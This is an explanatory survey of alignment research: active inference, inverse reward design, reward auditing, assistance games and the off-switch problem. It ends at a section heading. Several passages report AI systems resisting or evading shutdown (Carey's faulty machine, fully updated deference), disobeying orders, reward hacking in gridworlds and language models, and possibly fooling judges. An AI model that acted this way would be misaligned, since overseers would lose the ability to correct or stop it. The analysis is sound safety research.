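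An information bonus also rewards an agent for learning things it can't use. In the example from O'Donoghue and colleagues, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives either 2 or −2 with equal probability. Suppose the agent's preferences are proportional to exp(r/β) and it plans one round ahead. Compared with action 1, trying action 2 lowers the expected log preference by 1/β nats and brings ln 2 nats of information, so the agent tries it whenever β is above 1.44, however many rounds are left. But the experiment is pointless with one round left and clearly worthwhile with a thousand. A planner that looks far enough ahead can account for this, though the information's value then comes from later rewards and the bonus is no longer needed.

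Active inference and control as inference also differ in where they encode the goal. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, point out that control as inference encodes value in a likelihood, the probability that a step is optimal, and leaves the model of the world unchanged. Active inference encodes value in the prior over observations, which biases the agent's model toward predicting that the agent's preferences will be met. Moving the value into the likelihood turns active inference into control as inference, at least when the agent can observe the state directly. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) likewise derives an equivalent of active inference from inference-based optimal control.

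Planning with a model that predicts its own success is worrying because it can make success look too likely, just as exact conditioning on success made a 10 percent gamble look like a 69 percent one. Recent formulations separate predictions from goals. Champion and colleagues use a "forecast" distribution for what the agent thinks will happen and a "target" distribution for what it should bring about. This is safer, but it also makes the scheme look more like conventional planning, which has a separate model and objective.

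### The dark room

The best-known objection to the free energy principle is that an agent seeking only to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must have a purpose beyond reducing surprise.

Adding curiosity does not fully answer the dark room objection. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) analyzes expected free energy without a separate preference distribution. If the agent's inference is exact, expected free energy is then the entropy of the predicted observations minus the information gain, which equals the ambiguity. In a perfectly dark room the agent knows what it will see, so ambiguity is zero, the minimum, and other plans can at best tie.

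Defenders of Friston's view reply that surprise always depends on the agent's model. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) argue in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* that evolution and experience give agents prior beliefs, such as an aversion to dehydration, and that most agents would find being shut in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point in terms of prior preferences, noting that a human does not expect to spend long periods in the dark, though a bat might.

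Another reply says that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about finding information and useful things outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that this would also explain the opposite behavior, since an agent that seeks out dark rooms is equally "optimistic" that it will end up in one.

The appeal to preferences answers the objection, but it makes the theory less ambitious. An agent can minimize free energy by staying in the room or by leaving it, depending on the distribution that evolution or an engineer gave it. For an artificial agent, someone has to decide whether that distribution should be more like the human's or the bat's.

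### Hard, soft and shaped preferences in a maze

Researchers have paid little attention to how these distributions should look. In December 2025, Torresan and colleagues compared four kinds in a three-by-three grid, where agents had to get from the top left square to the bottom right. "Hard" preferences put nearly all the probability on one square, while "soft" ones spread it according to distance from the goal. Agents with "goal shaping" had a separate distribution for each time step, marking out a route, while the others used one distribution throughout. Ten agents of each kind played 200 episodes. They knew which square they were in but had to learn what their actions did. They chose among 256 four-move plans, six of which reached the goal.

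Agents with hard, shaped preferences did best, and all ten reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onward. Those with soft, shaped preferences took longer to learn and still failed occasionally. Without shaping, the success rate fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered to at least 60 percent in most episodes, with soft preferences doing slightly better than hard ones. The unshaped agents learned more about the maze and found all six routes, whereas the shaped ones mostly kept to one.

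The more troubling result concerns how the unshaped agents scored their plans. At some points they rated plans that miss the goal above plans that reach it, largely because they had seldom tried the failing plans and didn't know where they led. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let the preferences give the goal square 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. The risk at each step is then

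- 0.08 if the agent is sure it will be on the goal square
- 4.61 if it is sure it will be on some other square
- 1.91 if it has no idea where it will be and spreads its belief evenly

A good route that the agent knows well has a total risk of 13.9, because it passes through three other squares before the goal. A plan whose results are completely unknown has a total risk of 7.6 over the same four steps. Shaping removes this problem for the marked route by making each intermediate square the preferred one when the agent reaches it, which lowers the total to 0.3.

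Torresan and colleagues call this an implicit drive to explore. In a maze it does little harm, and it eventually helps agents learn what the neglected plans do. Elsewhere it would make agents less cautious, because a plan scores better when its consequences are unknown. The decision rule often kept the unshaped agents from choosing badly. For each possible next move, they added up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended it, rather than following the single most probable plan, and the six good plans together usually outweighed the bad ones.

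### Safety claims and the evidence for them

Friston and colleagues make the broadest case for building AI this way in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022). They imagine a network of people and artificial agents that share beliefs and goals, with reducing uncertainty as a basic drive. The paper is a research agenda and does not test whether such agents are safe. The experiments that Da Costa and colleagues cite mostly concern performance. In those experiments, active inference was comparable and sometimes superior to reinforcement learning at collecting reward, with marked gains in volatile environments. Da Costa and colleagues say it is still an open issue how to scale active inference up to the harder problems that reinforcement learning already handles.

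Torresan and colleagues suggest that designers can shape an agent's behavior transparently by specifying its preferences. This is plausible in a maze with nine labeled squares, but in larger systems a neural network learns its own internal states. Champion and colleagues warn that these states may be too entangled to interpret, which would make it hard to specify preferences over them.

The practical alternative is to write preferences over observations, but these can conflict with the agent's model. In an example from Champion and colleagues, a sensor identifies each of two states correctly 60 percent of the time, and a designer wants one of the readings to appear 80 percent of the time. Even if the world were always in the matching state, that reading would appear only 60 percent of the time. Solving for the implied preferences over states gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1, so no distribution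 over states corresponds to what the designer asked for. An agent can still plan if it uses only the preferences over observations.

Observations are also proxies. Large active inference systems often treat the reward signal from a standard reinforcement learning environment as the preferred observation. An agent with a strong prior preference for seeing high average traffic speed would have the same incentive to block the highway on-ramps as the cars in Laidlaw and colleagues' study.

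Curiosity is the other supposed advantage, but the logarithm in the formula makes it hard to balance information against the risk of disaster. Suppose an experiment has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and yields ln 2 nats of information, while the alternative is safe and yields none. If the two are otherwise equally good, the agent will refrain from the experiment only if 0.01 × ln(1/c) is greater than ln 2, where c is the preference probability for the disaster. That requires c to be below about 10⁻³⁰. If a designer set c to one in a billion, which looks extremely cautious, the agent would still run the experiment. Setting c to exactly zero gives an infinite penalty to every plan with any chance of disaster, so if all the available plans carry some chance, the agent can't distinguish reckless plans from careful ones.

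## Inverse reward design and the stated objective as evidence

Control as inference and active inference start from a given goal, written as a reward or as a distribution over observations. Inverse reward design (IRD) instead infers which true rewards would have led a designer to write a given proxy for the environments they had in mind.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. Alice expects only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that works on test maps made of those. The robot later comes across lava, which never occurred to her. If it takes her reward literally, it may drive into the lava. But a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behavior on her test maps, so the reward she wrote is no evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

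Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older method, infers rewards from behavior, such as an expert's driving, while inverse reward design (IRD) infers them from a reward function that a designer wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare IRD to how people understand language. A listener who hears that some apples are red usually concludes that others are not, because the speaker could have said "all". IRD likewise interprets a reward in light of the other rewards the designer could have written.

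### From a written reward to a posterior

The reward for a route is w·φ, where φ counts features, such as the squares of each terrain the robot crosses, and w gives each feature a weight. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote and φ(w̃) the average feature counts when the robot plans with them on the training map. If the true weights are w, the likelihood is

P(w̃ | w) = exp(λ w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w)

A proxy is therefore probable if it leads to training behavior that scores well under the true reward. λ is the assumed competence of the designer, Alice. When λ is zero, she writes rewards at random, and as λ grows she becomes more likely to pick one that gives the best possible training behavior. Z(w) is the sum of exp(λ w·φ(w̃′)) over every reward w̃′ she could have written. Combining this likelihood with the prior P(w) gives the posterior.

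For example, suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over six squares of dirt and one over four squares of grass. Dirt costs 1 per square. Grass costs either 1 or 3, with equal prior probability. Alice can write a reward that sends the robot over the dirt or one that sends it over the grass, and she writes the first. At λ = 0.5, the probability of that choice is

- if grass costs 3: e^−3 / (e^−3 + e^−6) = 0.95
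- if grass costs 1: e^−3 / (e^−3 + e^−2) = 0.27

The posterior probability that the penalty for grass is 3 is then 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.27), or 78 percent. At λ = 2 it would be 98 percent. Alice's reward doesn't determine λ, so whoever sets λ is judging how far to trust her.

The numerator, e^−3, is the same in both cases because the dirt route contains no grass. Everything the robot learns about grass therefore comes from Z, which measures how well Alice could have done by writing a different reward. Z is also the hardest part to compute, because in realistic problems it is an integral over a vast space of possible rewards, and evaluating the integrand at each one requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do.

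Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One samples a limited number of alternative rewards, plans with each and adds up the results. They found that it helps to include the candidate w among the samples. The other borrows its normalizing constant from a standard form of IRL and adds up over routes instead of rewards:

Z(w) ≈ [Σ exp(w·φ(route))]^λ

In effect, the robot pretends that Alice demonstrated the behavior her reward produces λ times, and then runs ordinary IRL on those demonstrations.

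### Why the lava weight stays unknown

Neither training route crosses lava, so the lava count is zero whichever reward Alice writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the numerator and Z, and her choice is equally likely under every lava weight. If the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior.

Suppose the prior gives a 90 percent chance that lava has no penalty and a 10 percent chance that it has a penalty of 20 per square. On a new map, the robot can cross two squares of lava or go around over six squares of dirt. Alice's reward has no lava term, so a robot that takes it literally assigns the crossing no penalty and crosses. Under the posterior, the crossing has an expected penalty of 2 × 2 = 4, compared with 6 for the dirt, so a robot that maximizes expected reward also crosses. The robot in the paper goes around because it plans for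 the worst case among rewards sampled from the posterior.

IRD therefore prevents the robot from treating a missing penalty as a penalty of zero, but it doesn't provide evidence that lava is dangerous. Whether the robot avoids lava also depends on its prior and its planner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid good things that Alice forgot to mention, like a giant pot of gold.

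### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. They measured how often robots touched lava.

In the side-effect condition, the robots had a detector for each terrain, including lava, and those using IRD avoided the lava. The hacking condition used two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. Rewards based on either sensor explained the proxy equally well, so the IRD robot headed for squares that both sensors read as the target. It went onto the lava less often than a robot that optimized the proxy literally.

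A designer who forgot about lava is unlikely to have built a lava detector, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test in which the robot saw 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one version, a linear model learned these values from 1,000 samples of the familiar terrains, and the results were close to those from the test with detectors. In the other, a classifier first labeled each square as target, dirt or grass, and every method did much worse. The classifier had no category for lava, so it was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. Using the classifier also made the inference harder, because IRD had to explain behavior based on these labels with a reward that was linear in the raw numbers.

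The experiments compare robots that take the stated reward literally with robots that infer a posterior over rewards and plan for the worst case. They don't include a robot that maximizes expected reward under the posterior, so they can't show the effect of the inference alone.

Literal optimization is still a realistic baseline. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models in text versions of older safety gridworlds. In one gridworld, four models all preferred a shortcut through a hazard whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini earned 28.1 points of visible reward but only 13.4 on a hidden score that accounted for safety. The gap widened when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller open models directly on the visible reward.

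### How experts actually write rewards

IRD can work well only if the prior gives some weight to a reward close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only linear rewards. They point out that if the robot saw terrain as color values, probably no linear function of those values would capture what Alice wants. Their error model treats a designer's mistakes as independent noise and does not account for systematic bias. The Lavaland experiments did not test this assumption because they involved no human designers.

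In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience write rewards for a small grid world. The agent had 200 steps and was supposed to spend as many of them as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Food and water appeared in random corners. Twenty-five participants wrote a reward that worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 wrote one that worked for opposite corners. Many rewards were right for easy layouts and wrong for harder ones, which supports the premise of inverse reward design.

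The mistakes followed a pattern, however. Most participants scored how good each state was without considering how rewards would add up over time. One of them gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative scores for both thirsty states. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

IRD would wrongly treat such a reward as evidence that the participant wanted endless drinking, because its likelihood depends on the written numbers only through the behavior they produce. A human reader would notice that the highest number goes to being fed, but the likelihood doesn't take that clue into account. A higher λ would make the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion.

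### Getting more evidence from designers

A single reward is thin evidence, and several extensions collect more. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* combines the proxies for separate environments by multiplying their likelihoods:

P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w)

The paper reports user studies with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4 percent less time on average than writing one reward for all of them. It also led to 69.8 percent less regret (the true reward lost by not acting optimally) in new environments. In follow-up studies that varied the difficulty and number of environments, the gains were smaller, at 25.7 and 43.6 percent respectively. Writing separate rewards worked best when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features. The participants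 had an easier job than real designers, because they could see the desired route and only had to write a reward that reproduced it.

These studies also tested the inference without worst-case planning, which the Lavaland experiments did not. Regret fell when the researchers treated the single joint reward as evidence and planned with the posterior average, so the inference helped on its own. But multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the designer's errors in different environments are independent. If a designer makes the same mistake in five environments, the robot counts it as five separate pieces of evidence.

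Plain IRD also reveals little about how the designer ranks the options that the robot rejects. In an example from *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), Alice writes a reward for a flight-shopping assistant, which correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight. The assistant can tell from this that she dislikes layovers, but not how she feels about overnight flights. The active version asks her to choose between two rewards, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which shows that avoiding the overnight flight is worth more to her than the $2 difference. The system selects whichever question it expects to be most informative. Questions that offer only a few rewards also make Z easier to compute, because the sum covers only those rewards.

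Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions gave better results in new environments than plain IRD. This was a best case, because the simulated designers erred exactly as the likelihood assumed, with λ at 0.5 for both. In another test, where the true reward was quadratic and the system considered only linear ones, additional answers made the system nearly certain about the reward, but it still performed badly in new environments.

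Asking the designer questions about the training environment still can't reveal the weight of something absent from it, such as lava. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the machine propose new environments and ask the designer to revise the reward for them. It favors environments where the designer's answer would be most informative, which tend to be edge cases where the current reward fails. In a simplified driving task, the car's behavior in new environments improved faster with this method. The method works best when the pool of simulated environments covers everything the car will meet after deployment, so someone must already have included the equivalent of lava in the simulator.

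*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) describes a method that gathers environments during deployment and asks a human about them in batches. A risk-averse planner keeps the robot cautious while it learns about new features.

### Auditing the objective of a language model

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply Bayesian reward inference to language models. They start with a base model and an "expert" version of it, which they trained with KL-regularized RL to avoid toxic text. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. Both versions continue the same prompts, and the Auditor looks for a reward that would explain the differences. It represents each text as a list of features φ and assumes a linear reward θ·φ. The prior on the weights θ is a normal distribution centered on zero, and the likelihood that the expert's text beats the base model's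 is

P(expert preferred | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·[φ(expert) − φ(base)])),

where α is a fixed scale.

Strictly speaking, the Auditor does inverse reinforcement learning, because it infers the proxy from behavior. Inverse reward design starts with the proxy and infers the intention behind it. A perfect audit of the detoxified model would therefore recover the toxicity classifier, including its mistakes.

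The inferred reward captures much, but not all, of the difference between the models. The table gives results for two sizes of Llama, an open model, including a separate test in which the expert was trained for helpfulness. The middle row is the probability that the reward scores a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one.

| Measure | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% |
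| Toxicity: non-toxic text scored above toxic text | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| Helpfulness: pairs ranked correctly | 72.5% | 72.9% |

Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The posterior narrowed every time. A single-round version had a far wider posterior but ranked pairs about as well, scoring 76.0 percent compared with 75.2 percent for the five-round version. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in rounds, so splitting the data does not by itself justify greater confidence.

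Bou and colleagues also used the average reward from each round's posterior to train the base model. The first round's reward led to reward hacking, with the model producing nontoxic but meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, the text was fluent and toxicity fell about as much as it did when the model was trained on the classifier itself. More evidence about the reward apparently helped. But the training used only the posterior average, so the greater uncertainty after round one had no effect on it.

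That uncertainty does help to detect unfamiliar inputs. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and tried to identify the affected outputs from three signals. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the variance of the inferred reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, the average reward about 0.63 to 0.70, and a toxicity classifier 0.55 to 0.58. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and a text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the form of the model, because the variance of a linear reward with independent weights is a weighted sum of squared features, which grows as a text moves away from the average.

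Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct a single reward instead of a posterior. They invert the formula for the optimum of KL-regularized RL to recover the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, from the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the base model's. Their reconstructed rewards correlated at 0.89 or higher with the true training rewards. They then break the reward into interpretable features and look for those that are unusually strong in known examples of reward hacking. These features identified hacked outputs with over 90 percent precision, but a form of hacking that nobody had noticed could remain in the part of the reward labeled clean.

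## Uncertainty about human wishes and willingness to be switched off

Inverse reward design learns from a reward that someone wrote before the robot started work, whereas in an assistance game the person stays involved and the machine learns what they want while helping them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined the game. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, later made the case to a wider audience in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist anyone who interferes with it. He proposes that machines should instead aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

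### One reward, known only to the person

In the game, a person and a machine share a single reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the person's action a_H, the machine's action a_R, and a parameter θ that encodes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with a prior over it and updates that prior as it watches the person act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the pair can play optimally even if the machine chooses its actions using only the current state and its posterior over θ.

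The machine still always maximizes its owner's reward, and it uses inference only to learn more about what that reward is. For example, a robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning shouldn't start wanting coffee for itself. Once the machine can learn nothing more, it picks the action with the highest average reward under its posterior.

Because both players receive the same reward, the person also has a reason to teach the robot what she wants. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ to a woman and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, and the true value is 0.52. Making two paperclips would yield 0.04 more on her own turn than making one of each. But a robot that assumes she is maximizing the value of her own two items would then make 90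 more paperclips, for a total of 92 × 0.52 = 47.8. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51.

With several people, the game also needs a rule for combining their wishes. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), the robot maximizes the sum of everyone's payoffs. This rule is a value judgment, and it gives each person a motive to exaggerate. The paper examines how far people are deterred from exaggerating by what they lose when they act against their own preferences.

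### Why an uncertain machine might leave its off switch alone

Russell's slogan for the shutdown problem is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that almost any goal gives a machine some reason to avoid being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether uncertainty about the goal can outweigh that reason. In its model, a machine is considering an action with value U to a person, who knows U when the machine does not. The machine can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

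A rational person allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Deferring therefore yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, so it is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, and the same must hold for the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the machine can do alone. Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. The reasoning is the same as for a standard theorem in decision theory, which says that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice. Here the information is whether the person presses the switch.

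Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring to a rational person has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks the action whenever U is −10.

People make mistakes, so let the person choose wrongly at rate e, whichever sign U has. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e,

which beats acting as long as e is below 0.4. Now let the machine become 99 percent sure that U is +10. Acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9 − 10e, so deferring wins only if the person errs less than 1 percent of the time.

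| Machine's belief about U | Acting | Deferring | Machine defers if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% +10, 40% −10 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 99% +10, 1% −10 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |
| 99% +10, 1% −500 | 4.9 | 9.9 − 14.9e | 34% |

With equal stakes, the machine defers exactly when it thinks the person is less likely than itself to be wrong. The last row shows that a confident machine can still have good reason to defer if it recognizes that a mistake would be very harmful, and that recognition has to come from its prior.

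Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², deferring beats its best alternative by

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(correction).

Here π′ is how quickly the probability of permission rises with U, and a correction means that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because corrections depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if corrections came at random. As the variance falls toward zero, so does the gain, and a machine that is certain of U defers only to a perfectly rational person. Sometimes that is the right result. For example, an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch.

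Designers can't fix the problem by making the machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In the paper's simulations, such a machine deferred more but was less useful to its owner. This loss of usefulness was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from.

### When the machine's model is wrong

Researchers call a machine corrigible if it accepts correction. Under the original definition, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates, a corrigible machine tolerates being switched off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. The off-switch theorem covers only the first of these requirements, and it assumes that the machine's beliefs about U are sound.

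*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single programming error can make a machine disobey an order to stop. In its example, a machine chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one machine out of ten, a sign error changes the risky path's reward to 2 + 52θ. The faulty machine is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but it values the risky path at either 2 or 54, so nothing it could learn about θ would make it choose the safe path or obey an order to stop partway along the risky one. Five percent of the time, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. These cases lower the game's expected value by 2.5, which is more than the best possible outcome is worth (2).

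If engineers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown order, the person can get an expected value of 0.9 by asking for the safe path and shutting down any machine that takes the risky one. But if a route around the button exists, the faulty machine takes it. Carey then tries giving machines a large reward for shutting down, which makes the sound machines shut down too. Giving each machine exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works only if avoiding the button would leave it worse off. If the machine could gain even slightly by avoiding the button, perhaps by putting the button's hardware to another use, it would avoid it.

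A defender of assistance games can reply that a bad enough bug defeats any design. Carey accepts that some part of the system must work, but objects that too much of it has to. An off switch is for when other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on a correct prior, a correct reward function and a correct list of actions. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a machine with no incentive to remove it. None of the machines in the paper achieves this, though Carey thinks it is probably feasible within the assistance-game framework.

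### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game makes the person's decision the machine's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, with other sources, a machine might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Suppose the person in the first example errs 10 percent of the time, which makes deferring worth 5. If the machine could disable its switch and study people's past behavior until it could tell the sign of U with 99 percent accuracy, that plan would be worth

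0.6 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.01 × 10 = 5.9,

so it would choose the plan over deferring.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned this into a general objection, the problem of fully updated deference. The machine defers because it can learn about people's wishes from their behavior. But it can get that information just by watching them, and eventually it will have learned all it can. From then on it maximizes the average of the objectives it still considers possible, which amounts to a fixed objective. A capable machine can foresee this, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown now in order to pursue the updated objective later.

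Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI is unsure about the color, and people could help it find out. But if it considers only hypotheses in which people want paperclips, it can't learn from their horror at the plan that they don't want any.

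The main reply is that this example assumes the mistake. If the hypothesis space includes the true reward and the machine interprets behavior correctly, a fully updated machine resists shutdown only when shutdown would be worse for people. The objection would then be another case of misspecification, like Carey's sign error. This seems right, but it means that uncertainty within a bad prior does not provide an off switch, and people want one largely because they can't be sure they specified the prior correctly. A more modest defense is that full updating may be a long way off and deference is useful until then. In the table, when the stakes are equal, the machine stops deferring as soon as it is surer of its own judgment than of the person's, which suggests how long deference might last.

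Some researchers therefore look for ways to make AI defer to humans that don't depend on its uncertainty about their wishes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for agents with incomplete preferences. These agents would be neutral between longer and shorter runs, so they would have no reason to influence when they stop. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead proposes giving the machine a small set of fixed safety objectives, including one based on whether its off switch still works.

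### Should the machine always obey?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order each round and uses the orders to infer its owner's preferences. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the owner is perfectly rational. If the owner is not, the robot serves the owner better by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are actually best.

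That holds for a robot with a correct model. In simulations with ten actions to choose from, Milli and colleagues left some features the owner cared about out of the robot's model. The robot then obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot became more obedient and still did better than the blindly obedient one. They advise erring on the side of a richer model.

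They also propose a check. The robot obeys its first ten orders while comparing each with what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. A robot with a sound model should agree with nearly every order, so frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something, and the robot then goes on obeying. In the simulations this recovered much of the loss from missing features. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one. It predicts its owner's orders perfectly, passes the check, and then always performs the bad action, so it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

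### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the person perfectly rational. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

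| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The user is therefore better off when the assistant acts without asking half the time, even though the user is rational.

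Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always asks if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If the user sees the whole number, the best assistant asks only half the time, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal again if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed. In the first example, that would raise the average payoff to 2. But if the assistant can tell the user only some of what it has observed, it may defer less than if it couldn't communicate at all. As AI systems come to know more than the people supervising them, deference will depend heavily on how well they can explain what they know.

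Even without hidden facts, a robot can misread a correction. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two four-block shapes together. After two blocks are in place, the shape the person wants requires the next block at the side, while the other shape allows it at the side or on top. A robot that assumes the person is just building, not signaling, treats a side placement as twice as likely under the wanted shape. If the robot's prior probability for the wanted shape is b, its posterior after a side placement is 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below 1/3. A robot that starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will therefore build that shape whatever the person does.

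Their solution is a robot that expects the person to choose moves that communicate the goal. Someone who wanted the other shape would put the block on top, since that leaves no doubt, so the robot can infer from a side placement that the person wants the first shape. In this class of games, a single move is enough to identify the goal, whatever the robot believed beforehand. The method assumes that people choose their moves this way, though Lazarski and Fisac argue that it makes the robot more responsive to them even when they don't.

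### Assistance games in Minecraft

Most early assistance games had about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10^400, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The assistant gains 1 point for each block it correctly places or removes and loses 1 for each mistake. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training nearly every block it placed was wrong. The paper's method trains a network to predict both the plan and the person's next move, then uses those predictions to search for good actions. This separates prediction from the choice of action, much as Bayesian decision theory does.

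With a simulated builder, the assistant built 26 percent of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3 percent. Human participants rated the first assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the other misplaced ones. Participants had no off switch, so the study shows only that such an assistant can learn from corrections, which is easier than accepting shutdown.

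One training experiment shows why it matters that the assistant and the person share a reward. To give PPO a clearer signal, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

They suggest training chatbots the same way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. An assistant that fooled the user would gain nothing, because the judge knows the task. But the judge's verdict is still a proxy reward, so the assistant could learn to fool the judge.

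*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives computationally efficient methods for a repeated version of the game that guarantee, in the long run, about 63 percent of the reward of the best joint policy. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe are different are the same.

### When a question is worth its cost

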